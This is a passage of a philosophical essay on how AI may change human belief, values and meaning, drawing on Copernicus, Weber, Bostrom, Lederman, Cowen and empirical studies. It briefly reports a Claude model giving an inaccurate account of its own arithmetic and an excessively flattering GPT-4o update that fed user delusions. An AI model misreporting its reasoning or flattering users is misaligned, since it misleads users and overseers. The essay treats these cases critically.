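The sixth mechanism, a change in how people perceive things, is closer to what Copernicus is supposed to have brought about. Ultrasound images, for example, made the foetus look like an independent being and a possible patient. People who already thought that a foetus deserved protection probably became more certain of it, while others came to see an illness that they could prevent, if necessary by abortion. People also borrow ideas from their machines to explain other things. Early physicists modelled the universe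 on the mechanical clock, and psychologists modelled the mind on the computer.

Sætra thinks robots may give people a new model of themselves, which he calls robotomorphy. He argues that scientists used rats as models for humans so widely that they began to think of humans as rat-like. People who live among robots may similarly begin to see departures from machine-like rationality as errors to eliminate, and may then be more willing to let software steer them. Cambria and colleagues hope that a humbler view of human intelligence will make people wiser, but that view could also make people easier to govern.

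*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that moral concepts affect how a new technology changes people's values. The ventilator raised a question about dying patients, and the concept of brain death helped people answer it. AI may instead undermine a concept that people already use to say what they want.

### When a better theory discards the terms of a goal

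In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc studied this problem in machines, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what the world contains. Suppose programmers build an agent that understands classical physics and tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to things that its best theory leaves out. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

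De Blanc proposed translating the goal into the new model. Let *U* be the function that gives each state in the old model a value, and let φ be a function that maps each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or to a set of probabilities over several. The value of a new state *s* is then *U*(φ(*s*)), averaged over any such probabilities. The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that made the two models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would using only the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

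De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

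The same translation gives an odder result for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, it would now value that square fully and the middle one about half as much, although nobody had given it a preference for the middle square. The original goal did not change because both corridors have a right end and the agent recognizes it in the same way.

De Blanc observed that humans face ontological crises too. A medieval Christian who hoped to rise to heaven had a goal that depended partly on the old ranking of places. In Newton's universe, no direction leads to a better region. Many believers kept the hope but stopped thinking of heaven as a place above the stars. Someone who wanted to live as nature intended had a harder problem, since physicists no longer described nature as having intentions. As both cases show, a discovery can make it impossible to keep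 a goal or value exactly as it was, yet leave open what should replace it.

Until recently, a mathematician who wanted to make an original discovery had no need to say exactly what she meant by that. A theorem that was new to her colleagues was new to everyone, and whoever discovered it had thought hard and usually understood why it was true. Machines can now separate novelty, hard thought and understanding. Klowden and Tao expect some AI systems to produce what they call "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal check but give readers little insight.

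Once machines make most discoveries, she has several ways to translate her goal. She could insist on a result that no person or machine has found, and expect to succeed very rarely. She could count a result as original if no human had found it, which would be like entering a chess tournament that excludes computers. She could care only about working it out for herself, as a climber may want to walk up a mountain that has a cable car. Or she could decide that she had wanted to understand things all along, and be happy to study a machine's proof and explain it to others.

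Each of these keeps part of the old goal, and nothing about the machines makes any one of them correct. She will probably be influenced by what her university rewards and what her friends admire. If mathematicians generally came to value working things out for themselves over being first, their values would have changed, not just their beliefs. Intellectual dignity could survive that change, because a person can still find out the truth through her own effort after a machine has found it. People who share in that dignity only because they belong to the species that produced Newton would be worse off.

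People can also redefine a word to protect their pride. Klowden and Tao recall that people once considered chess a good measure of intelligence. When programs began to beat the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves, people largely abandoned the measure rather than conclude that the programs were intelligent.

### Discovery and invention

The Earth was moving long before Copernicus corrected people's beliefs about it, but an AI system doesn't exist until somebody builds it. People therefore have a choice about AI that they never had about the Earth's motion. Galileo could reasonably argue that it was futile to order astronomers to disbelieve a proof, but his argument doesn't apply when a government forbids a company to train a model, because the ban doesn't require anyone to disbelieve anything. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr describe AI as a potential fourth humiliation,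 in a series that began with Copernicus, and conclude that regulation and human-centred development could soften or even prevent it.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that people often discover things by building them. The Wright brothers built a new machine, and its flight in 1903 showed that a powered machine heavier than air could carry a person, which had been possible all along. Bratton asks whether AI is likewise partly "a discovery of a generic quality of intelligence", one that would have worked whenever somebody tried it. Klowden and Tao leave room for both descriptions when they write that people are "discovering (or creating)" other intelligences. On this view, engineers have found out that reasoning, planning and the use of language do not require a living brain, and people would still know this if companies switched off every AI system.

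The reply works for the losses that Mazlish and Bratton describe. People who believed that only a living brain could reason were always wrong, just as people who believed that the Earth stood still were. But the reply doesn't work for the loss of first place, because humans really were the most capable thinkers on Earth until engineers recently changed that. People who lose first place to a machine therefore can't take pride in having seen through an old mistake, as Stoffel's optimists could.

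AI also differs from the Earth's orbit in that its character depends on who builds it and what they train it to do, while the orbit would have been the same whoever had discovered it. The AI systems therefore have owners, unlike the planets to which Klowden and Tao compare them.

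## The view that AI breaks the pattern

People who lost their place in the old cosmos could take pride in having found out the truth about it. It's less clear what could console people who are no longer the best thinkers, and some writers conclude that this loss will go deeper than the earlier ones. Others think AI could bring back the sense that hidden powers are at work in the world, which science is supposed to have removed. These expectations are nearly opposite, but if either is right, the history from Copernicus to Darwin is a poor guide to what comes next.

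### Discovery as a scarce good

Weber said that scientists should accept being surpassed and even hope for it: "We cannot work without hoping that others will advance further than we have." A scientist whose results go out of date has still contributed, because her successors started from them. Weber assumed that the successors would be people. He called it a "childish notion" that a mathematician could get valuable results just by sitting at a desk with a ruler or calculating machines, since the results depended on ideas, which people cannot summon at will. Once machines have ideas too, a scientist can no longer assume that anyone will need hers.

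*ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, describes his weekly fits of dread about a world in which machines do all the work. He grew up believing that one way to live well was to discover something. But "a territory, once seen, can't be seen first again", he writes. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and wrote that he had come to an "awful place" without "the reward of priority". If machines reach every worthwhile theorem first, all mathematicians will be in Scott's position. And if making discoveries is good in itself, humanity will have lost something it can't get back. Copernicus caused no such loss, because his work left astronomers with more to discover.

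Lederman eventually decided that the argument fails. Suppose an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse, because he still saved a great many people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, not for being first. The result may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

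The example may show less than Lederman wants. The alien never told anyone on Earth, so Fleming's patients still needed him. A chemist who works out a new antibiotic after an AI system has already published it gets the joy and the understanding, but she doesn't save anybody, and saving people is what made Fleming's life so admirable. Someone could therefore agree with Lederman that priority is worthless and still think that human discoverers stand to lose most of what made their work important.

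### Whether people need to be needed

Lederman discusses this kind of loss separately. He uses "service" for work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he thinks that service, unlike discovery, is good in itself. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, a factory manager promises that robots will free everyone from "the degradation of labor", and his engineer replies that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". As Lederman reads his 1844 notebooks, the young Karl Marx went further and held that people become fully human by producing what others need, so nobody could fully realize human nature in a world without needed work.

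Lederman agrees that the end of service would be a loss, but denies that it would leave humanity worse off overall. One of his reasons is that most work is bad. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, published a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" after failing to find a job that left him time for himself. It became popular with overworked young people across China. But this shows only that many people dislike their jobs, and someone who hates his job can still be glad that his mother needs him.

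Lederman's other reason is better. A nurse who regretted the end of disease because it left her without patients would seem to have cared about the wrong thing, an attitude he calls narcissism. Her regret would make more sense as grief for a way of life she had loved, since people can grieve for something and still think it good that it is gone.

Lederman understands his own dread this way. In the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, young people no longer speak the local dialects, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The old people grieve for what has gone, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when food was less certain. Lederman was raised to believe that the prize goes to whoever is first. He doubts he would know how to be proud of a life devoted to friends, art and games, but he thinks the next generation will learn to be.

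If Lederman is right, the loss will fall mainly on people who are already adults when the change comes. But the contentment of later generations would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing, because people who never learned to value discovery wouldn't miss it even if it were valuable. His case therefore has to rest on his claim, which many people already believe, that love, friendship and art matter more than work.

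Part of his dread doesn't depend on making discoveries himself. He says that his own work lies in a backwater, but he understands enough of what leading scientists and artists do to feel part of a common effort. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, worries that people will understand even a benevolent superintelligence no better than cockroaches understand people. Most people share in intellectual dignity only by following some of what others have found out. They could lose that share without losing a job or a prize, unless the machines were also very good at explaining.

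### What survives when nobody needs human effort

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers the most extreme version of the problem. He supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. The result is what he calls a post-instrumental condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the end of jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. Deep redundancy extends to leisure activities. Someone who exercises to stay healthy would have no reason to if tiny machines could condition their body while they slept, and no reason to study if AI could edit the knowledge into their brain.

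These devices are speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Anyone who does something only for its result has a reason to stop once they can get the result without the effort. The activities that survive are those people value for some other reason.

Pleasure is the easiest value to preserve. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's remark that a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be no less valuable than one a century earlier. People could also appreciate art and contemplate scientific truths that machines had discovered, perhaps with improved minds. Those who want some risk of failure could find what Bostrom calls artificial purposes in games, in a broad sense that includes climbing Everest. The climb isn't pointless now, even though a climber can already hire a helicopter to the summit.

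An artificial purpose is a chosen value, so it seems to invite the mockery that Weber directed at intellectuals who choose a faith. A climber can give up whenever he tires of pretending that the summit matters. To get round this, Bostrom suggests that person A could arrange to be sad unless person B climbs Everest. B then has a reason to climb that doesn't depend on his own wishes, and no machine can do the climbing for him. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten rightly finds this gimmicky, because A has agreed to be sad only to give B something to do. A football team creates the same kind of reason more naturally, because a player who gives up at half-time disappoints people who really wanted to win.

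Some purposes need no such arrangement because it matters who performs the act. The First Things essay observed that nobody can send a robot to synagogue in his place, and the same is true of fasting on Yom Kippur. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can do so. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis, by contrast, may not care who makes it.

The reviewer doubts that sport and religion would be safe. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, the gold medal might go to whoever missed the fewest training sessions. If people became clever enough to work out which religion is true, going to church might feel like a routine obligation. The first objection is a good one for contests, but a climber can enjoy a route he knows he will finish. The second assumes that worship needs uncertainty, but Christians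 who expect to see God face to face also expect to keep worshipping him then.

Bostrom concedes that life in his utopia would lack an ingredient of meaning on one leading theory, developed by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, because people would no longer produce anything of value. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good shouldn't be enough, and proposes a theory of meaning on which it can be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals. Nor does Bostrom explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, which he would have to do to show that pleasure makes up for a loss of meaning.

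Bostrom's answer resembles what medieval Christians believed about heaven. They thought the saints there weren't useful, since God needed no help, and that their happiness consisted in knowing and enjoying him. Machines that made human effort unnecessary would therefore threaten the worth people earn by what they do far more than the worth medieval Christians believed God had given them. But those Christians expected to enjoy something infinitely better than themselves. Bostrom's utopians would have splendid art, and it is harder to say whether enjoying art could also make life worthwhile for people who aren't useful.

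### Rivals for attention

Kahane argues that humans are immensely significant if nothing else competes with them for attention. If he is right, humans could also lose some of that significance to AI. Until recently, any rivals of comparable intelligence would have had to be on other planets, but people may now be building some. If an AI system were conscious and could suffer, its suffering would deserve attention, and a company could run millions of copies of it. Humanity would then make up a smaller part of what matters, though no human life would become less valuable.

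Intelligence alone would not have this effect. If only conscious beings matter in themselves, then a machine that proves every theorem but feels nothing competes for attention no more than a lifeless planet does. Unconscious machines that did everything better than people would therefore make people useless without making them less significant. Conscious machines with only the abilities of a dog could make people less significant without making them useless. Nobody has established whether any existing AI system is conscious, though about 10 per cent of adults think that AI already is, according to a poll cited in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*.

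It isn't obvious that anyone should mind being less significant in this sense. When a second child is born, the first gets a smaller share of her parents' attention, but few parents would say the family is worse off. The more serious question for the first child is the practical one of who gets the attention and the resources that go with it.

### Cowen's excess of meaning

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning" and exhausted by it, because they will have to rebuild all their institutions. He makes this prediction in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has already advertised for one person to do the work of a whole think tank with the help of AI agents.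 Cowen thinks adapting to AI will take less than the forty years Americans needed to learn how best to distribute electricity, but much longer than the year or two that some people at Anthropic have told him it will take.

He doesn't expect mass unemployment. Many people would gather data that AI systems lack or take part in medical experiments, and others would move abroad to help people there adopt AI on their own terms. Peruvians who want to keep their institutions a certain way, for example, may want a person to listen to their concerns even if a machine could give better advice. He thinks people will work harder for now, because anyone, even a dog trainer, who learns to use AI early will have an advantage.

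Cowen's forecast of intense work is a good answer to Lederman for the next few decades, because rebuilding hospitals and legal systems would give people plenty of ways to be of service. But Cowen also says this period will end in a "leisure dividend", which at 64 he doesn't expect to live to see unless AI greatly extends his life. He places the life of playing the flute and petting sheep in "some very distant future". Bostrom is asking about that future, while most of Cowen's forecast is about the transition to it.

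Two parts of the forecast could last longer. Cowen thinks people will still care that a human made certain things. He says a love song means more from Taylor Swift, who has been in love, and he says the same of philosophy by Hegel or Adam Smith. He also expects people to keep arguing about who has the right to govern, even if machines could argue better, because people won't leave it to the machines. In both cases, it matters who performs the act, so both could survive in Bostrom's utopia. The second could survive only if people still have the power to decide, which depends on who controls the machines.

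Even during the transition, some people would find more meaning than others. Cowen expects people he calls "AI maniacs" to flourish, such as a fifteen-year-old who already runs a company using AI agents. He guesses that two-thirds of the well-educated professionals who succeed by following the rules will lose their position over 20 or 25 years. He jokes that they will end up as middle managers in Houston on a fifth of the salary. They won't starve, but it's hard to see how their lives would be full of meaning.

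Cowen also tends to treat drama as meaning. A family whose house has flooded has an urgent task and high stakes, but would rather have neither. Cowen describes people who work out how to govern AI and then have to start again three months later when new models appear. They sound much like Weber's modern people, who grow tired of life but never satiated with it.

### Whether AI is calculable

The case for re-enchantment starts from Weber's definition of disenchantment as the belief that nothing is in principle beyond calculation. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot could explain how it arrived at a particular answer, and the engineers who built it often couldn't either. On this argument, scientists have created the kind of power they were supposed to have abolished, one that people consult without understanding it.

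Weber's definition allows for users who don't know how a technology works, like his streetcar passenger, who counts on the car to move. His next example suggests that it also allows for some disagreement among experts. He bet that if there were any economists in the hall, almost every one would give a different answer when asked how money can buy things, sometimes more and sometimes less. He did not conclude that money was magic. People who disagree about an explanation can all believe that there is one and that somebody could find it.

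Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue in *Enchanted Determinism* that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, both intensifies disenchantment and challenges it. Instead of writing rules, programmers train a network on many examples, from which it learns statistical patterns. A network may recognize faces accurately without referring to eyes, noses or mouths. Institutions can use such networks to calculate things that once required human judgment, but the people who build the networks can't fully explain why they work so well.

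Some of those people have talked about magic themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the success of deep learning was largely "still a kind of magic". François Chollet, a researcher at Google, described ad hoc ways of modifying learning algorithms as "folklore and magic spells". The comparison used to be an insult, as when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus likened AI researchers to alchemists in 1965 to suggest that early successes were hiding deeper failures. Campolo and Crawford are more interested in what happens when the systems succeed.

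Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for the way people describe AI systems as beyond scientific understanding yet trust them to detect a person's identity, emotions and character. They think this protects the companies involved. If nobody can say why a hospital's software ranked a patient low, it is hard to hold anybody responsible. By enchantment they mean a way of talking about the systems, not anything magical in them. This way of talking can serve the powerful, much as Spinoza thought superstition did.

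Weber combined two beliefs, that people could learn how a thing works and that they could calculate what it will do. An engineer who can calculate how a streetcar will move also understands it, but being able to calculate what a large language model will do doesn't bring the same understanding. The model consists of a long list of numbers and instructions for combining them, so anyone with the list and enough computing power can calculate its answer to a question. Yet someone who did all the arithmetic by hand would not learn from it why the model gave that answer.

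Astronomers after Newton also didn't know what caused gravity, but they could predict its effects from a short law. Often the only way to find out what a large model will do is to run it.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, are trying to close this gap. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network turned the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities, a method nobody had programmed. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of the company's Claude models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

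The following year, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the plausible but wrong explanation that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

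This work supports Weber. The researchers took measurements, changed something and checked their predictions, and what they still can't explain looks like unfinished work. But it also shows how much Weber's view depends on the words "in principle". Suppose that a complete explanation of one answer ran to a million pages. No one could read it, so people would have to ask another AI system for a summary and trust it. Weber's passenger trusts the streetcar too, but he can assume that an engineer somewhere understands it. If no human understood the AI system, people could still believe that it was calculable, but they would be wrong to believe that they could learn how it worked.

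### Mystery in use

Most users will never read interpretability research, and they can find a chatbot uncanny whatever the experts know. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, by Thomas Pollak, Hamilton Morrin and Murray Shanahan, gives the fullest account of this reaction. They define philosophical vertigo as a loosening of the criteria people ordinarily use to make sense of things and keep their hold on reality. People who have it become unsure what kinds of beings exist and whom to believe. They also feel that enormous changes are about to happen, which makes everything seem urgent and full of meaning. People who never use a chatbot can experience some of this through the news.

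To explain how such feelings could become a belief system, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studies how gods and spirits come to feel real. In some charismatic churches, believers start by imagining both sides of a conversation with God. They hear his voice as their own, and it seems to come from outside only after months of practice. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately, at any hour. It also makes a pastor or friend less likely to notice when something is going wrong.

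Online communities have formed around the idea of a digital awakening, with the spiral as a favourite symbol. Some members say their turning point came in spring 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it excessively flattering. In rare cases, chatbots have encouraged delusions that ended in hospitalisation or death. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan regard these cases as the visible extreme of a much more widespread and usually milder phenomenon.

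If the paper is right, Taylor may have been too quick to say that modern people can recover only a fragile version of the old experience of spirits. Someone who hears from a hidden intelligence every evening doesn't seem to have a firm boundary between himself and the world. But the paper offers its mechanisms largely as hypotheses, and it doesn't count how many people feel this way. Josephson-Storm's evidence suggests that many people already believed in spirits before chatbots existed, and some of them may now think they are talking to a spirit when a chatbot answers them.

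An essay for the John Templeton Foundation makes the opposite prediction. Its writer, a researcher who has linked the rise of AI to declining religiosity, thinks AI disenchants people by explaining everything immediately, correctly or not, so that they no longer have to tolerate not knowing. The essay cites an analysis of more than 13,000 ChatGPT sessions in which users sent an average of only 1.7 messages per conversation. Most people evidently get an answer and leave. But an average this low can still include a few people who talk for hours, and severe philosophical vertigo would be found among them. The same person might also ask for a recipe in one conversation and about the purpose of her life in another.

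### Religious futures

The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat described two opposite possibilities in a 2026 column. In the first, AI leads people to believe that their own minds are just computers, and belief in the soul declines. In the second, consciousness seems more mysterious, people turn to mystical experience because computers can't have it, and religion attracts those who want to insist that humans are exceptional. He also sees a future between the two, in which most people are merely unsettled, neither clearly atheist nor devout, and says Silicon Valley often feels this way to him already.

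Douthat's main example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, a famous atheist, who wrote an admiring essay about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which he called "Claudia". Douthat thinks Dawkins faces a mystery either way. If Claude is conscious, engineers have built a conscious mind without knowing how consciousness works. If it isn't, then intelligence doesn't require consciousness, and it becomes hard to explain why humans evolved to be conscious.

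Neither alternative is as strange as he suggests. People brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was, so they can make things they don't understand. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, but biologists can still explain what feathers do for birds. Likewise, consciousness might be how brains achieve what machines achieve by other means. How consciousness arises is a deep unsolved problem, but that doesn't show that it involves a force beyond calculation.

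Cowen expects AI to change religion whether or not it changes what people believe about the soul. He is fairly sure that the best language models are better sources of knowledge about the Bible than any priest, so he expects believers to take their questions to the models and clergy to lose some authority. He guesses that about 2 per cent of people will use AI to write sacred books, mostly as additions to existing religions. This would be secularization in the sense that religious authorities would be weaker, but the number of religions would grow. The change would resemble the Reformation, when Protestants began reading the Bible for themselves, more than anything that followed from Newton's work.

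Douthat wrote while awaiting Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which the Vatican published on 25 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, was one of the most anticipated speakers at the presentation, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

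Leo XIV (2026) opens *Magnifica Humanitas* by writing that humanity faces a "pivotal choice", and that one option is a new Tower of Babel. He begins his account of the foundations of Catholic social teaching with the human person as an image of God, then turns to the equal dignity of all human beings. People receive this dignity, so a machine that outthinks them can't take it away. Leo also discusses transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology) and presents divine grace as the authentic way to become "more than human".

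This comes close to Douthat's second future, in which religion defends what is special about humans. But Leo also devotes part of the encyclical to the dignity of work, discussing its value and unemployment separately. If people's dignity came only from God and not from what they accomplish, losing a job would matter mainly because of the lost wages. Catholics who believe that no machine can lower their worth may still share some of Lederman's dread.

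## Whether discoveries themselves change belief, values and meaning

Forecasts about AI and religion, like Douthat's, usually assume that people who learn something surprising about minds or machines will then change their faith. The comparison with the scientific revolution further requires that a discovery convince people, that their new belief change what they worship, permit or admire, and that this change make their lives feel more or less meaningful. Nobody can test what would have happened in the seventeenth century without Galileo, and scientists can easily get credit for changes that others made, such as the end of the witch trials, which was the work of judges. But economists and psychologists have measured some of these steps in more recent populations.

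A discovery can reach people as an idea, which changes only those who hear it and take it seriously, or as a tool, which can change the lives of people who have never thought about the science behind it. Women could take chloroform in childbirth without accepting a theory of pain. Copernicus gave most people only an idea, since few had any use for tables of planetary positions. AI reaches people in both ways, since someone may read that machines can reason and also use one to write letters. If AI changes people's values mainly as a tool, Copernicus is the wrong precedent, even if the change is large.

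### Lessons about evolution

School lessons about evolution can show the effect of an idea almost on its own, because they give teenagers no new powers. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) studied how such lessons affect people later in life. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 American states expanded the coverage of evolution in their science standards and 15 reduced it. Arold compared students who started high school in the same state before and after a change, and checked whether they differed more than students of the same ages in states that had left their standards alone. Comparing one state with another would prove little, because states that teach more evolution may simply have more residents who already accept it.

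This works only if the year of each change was more or less an accident. Arold argues that it was, because the timing depended on election dates, board members' terms of up to nine years, and very close votes. Florida's board adopted evolution in 2008 by four votes to three, after a last-minute redraft that replaced "evolution" with "the scientific theory of evolution". The Texas board twice voted eight to seven against attempts to weaken the teaching of evolution, then approved a subtler one in 2009.

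Each state's standards had a score from 0, for no coverage or a creationist treatment, to 1, for very thorough coverage. In simplified form, Arold's model is:

outcome = β × score + state + year of birth + year of survey + personal background

Here β is the effect of going to school under a standard that scores 1 instead of 0. For knowledge of evolution, β was 5.8 percentage points, a modest gain given that the average student in the last year of high school answered 32 per cent of the questions correctly. The standards had no effect on knowledge of other scientific topics.

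The effect on belief was much larger. In a national survey of about 1,800 adults who had been to high school in these years, 58 per cent said that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. For this question β was 33 percentage points. The respondents had left school and were not being graded, so they probably meant what they said. People raised as mainline Protestants changed most. Those raised as evangelicals or without a religion changed less, presumably because more of them had made up their minds before the lesson.

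The figure of 33 points should be treated with some caution, because it has a wide margin of error and few students experienced the full difference between a 0 and a 1. Arold estimates that very thorough standards in every state would raise belief by about a fifth of its current level, or 12 points. When he used a newer statistical method to examine the two groups of states separately, he found clear effects where states had cut their coverage of evolution. Where states had expanded it, the effects were small and could have been due to chance, until he left out the students with the highest and lowest scores. Still, the lessons affected some people's choice of career. Adults who had studied under a thorough standard were about 23 per cent more likely to work in the life sciences, though very few people work in that field.

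Arold found no sign that the same people became less religious. Across thirteen measures, including churchgoing, prayer and religious affiliation, he estimated an average fall of 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.8. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 16 points and a rise of 10, so his conclusion that teaching evolution does not crowd out religion is stronger than the evidence supports. The share who called themselves religious fell by an estimated 21 points, but that estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could well have been zero.

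His study also tests value change directly, although he included the test mainly to check his method. He looked at seventeen political outcomes, including attitudes to abortion, same-sex marriage and capital punishment. On average they moved by 0.2 percentage points, and a true effect of more than about 10 points in either direction is unlikely. So a lesson that changed what many people believed about human origins seems to have had little effect on their politics.

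These results fit the example of Asa Gray, who accepted natural selection and kept his belief in God. But by 2005 Americans had been arguing about Darwin for almost 150 years, and a teenager who wanted to keep her faith could find a church that had already reconciled it with evolution. Adam Sedgwick had no such help when he read the *Origin* in November 1859. Arold's results are therefore better evidence about a familiar discovery than about something new, such as what people are learning about AI.

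### Telling people that free will is an illusion

The claim that free will is an illusion applies to each person individually, so by Freud's standard it ought to hurt more than astronomy did. It also seems to bear on morality more directly than evolution does, because a person who thinks she could not have acted otherwise may see no reason to blame herself for cheating.

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested whether reading arguments against free will changes how people behave. They gave 30 students one of two passages by Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. One called free will an illusion, and the other did not discuss it. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer that supposedly had a fault and would show them each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion pressed it less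 often. In a second experiment, students marked their own tests and paid themselves for each correct answer, and those who had read statements against free will took more money. Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues later cited this work and a study of aggression in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, when discussing the worry that widespread doubt about free will could undermine morality.

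Other psychologists could not reproduce the result. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found in 2015 that reading arguments against free will had no effect on cheating. Their participants might not have understood Crick's prose, or the questionnaire might have measured their beliefs badly, so another team randomly assigned 621 people to either the earlier materials or a revised version with simpler arguments and a more reliable questionnaire. The revisions made no difference, and the arguments changed neither how much people cheated nor what they said about free will.

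Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. Across these experiments, arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. This is a small effect, roughly enough to move an average person down 12 places in a group of 100 ranked by strength of belief. But after accounting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that the change in belief affected behaviour.

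A few minutes' reading is a weak test. Someone who doubts free will for a quarter of an hour still has the conscience she grew up with. People whose parents, teachers and courts had always rejected free will might behave differently, though not obviously worse. A judge who decided that a burglar could not have done otherwise might give him a shorter sentence, and a mother might become more patient with her son. As with evolution, people need some further principle to decide what to do in light of the discovery.

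### What authors wrote about in England

*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) examined 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. It found that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century, and that books combining science with political economy, the study of trade and government, used more of the language of progress during the Enlightenment.

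Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2024) explained the method in an earlier draft. A computer reduced each book to a list of word stems and their frequencies, ignoring word order. It then found 60 topics by looking for words that tended to appear in the same books. The researchers grouped the topics under science, religion and political economy, and calculated how much of each book belonged to each group. They also scored books for words associated with progress, and for terms from the indexes of a Victorian handbook of machinery.

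The middle of the eighteenth century is a plausible date for the separation if Newton's success allowed authors to discuss nature without discussing God. That is two centuries after Copernicus and a century before Darwin. The draft, which used only 173,031 works, put the start of the separation in the seventeenth century, so the date seems to depend a good deal on the sample or the method.

The study also measures vocabulary, and an author who leaves God out of a book may still believe in him, as a country parson writing about drainage in 1780 might have. Word counts also can't distinguish authors who praise improvement from those who mock it. The digitized collection contains few short-lived publications such as sermons, so it under-represents some of the religious writing that people read.

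The results on progress are more relevant to values, because the belief that people should use knowledge to improve human life is itself a value. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that thinkers such as Bacon and Newton encouraged this belief, and that it helped cause the industrial revolution. Almelhem and colleagues found it most strongly in works that combined science with trade and manufacture. In their draft, works of pure science were largely neutral about progress. If that is right, writers became hopeful more because of what engineers and merchants might do with science than because of what astronomers had discovered about the heavens.

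### Whether wealth came first

If Svozil is right that science made people freer largely by making them richer, countries should first grow rich and then become less religious and more tolerant.

Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, found the opposite order. Nobody ran worldwide surveys of values in 1910, so they used surveys from 1990 to 2014, covering 109 countries, and sorted the answers by the decade in which people were born. They assumed that people largely keep the values they form when young, so that the answers of those born in the 1910s preserve something of that time. They then asked which variable predicted the other:

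GDP now = *a* × earlier GDP + *b* × earlier secularization

secularization now = *c* × earlier secularization + *d* × earlier GDP

GDP here means the value of a country's output per person. With a gap of two decades, *b* was clearly positive and *d* was close to zero. A country one standard deviation more secular had output per person about $1,000 higher ten years later and $5,000 higher thirty years later, in 1990 dollars. Earlier wealth did not predict later secularization.

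Ruck and colleagues then added a measure of tolerance, based on whether people thought divorce, abortion, homosexuality and suicide could be justified. With tolerance included, *b* fell from 0.28 to 0.01, while tolerance predicted growth well. Countries that became more secular without becoming more tolerant did not later grow richer. Tolerance and secularization already went together among people born in the 1910s, when secularization had almost no relation to wealth.

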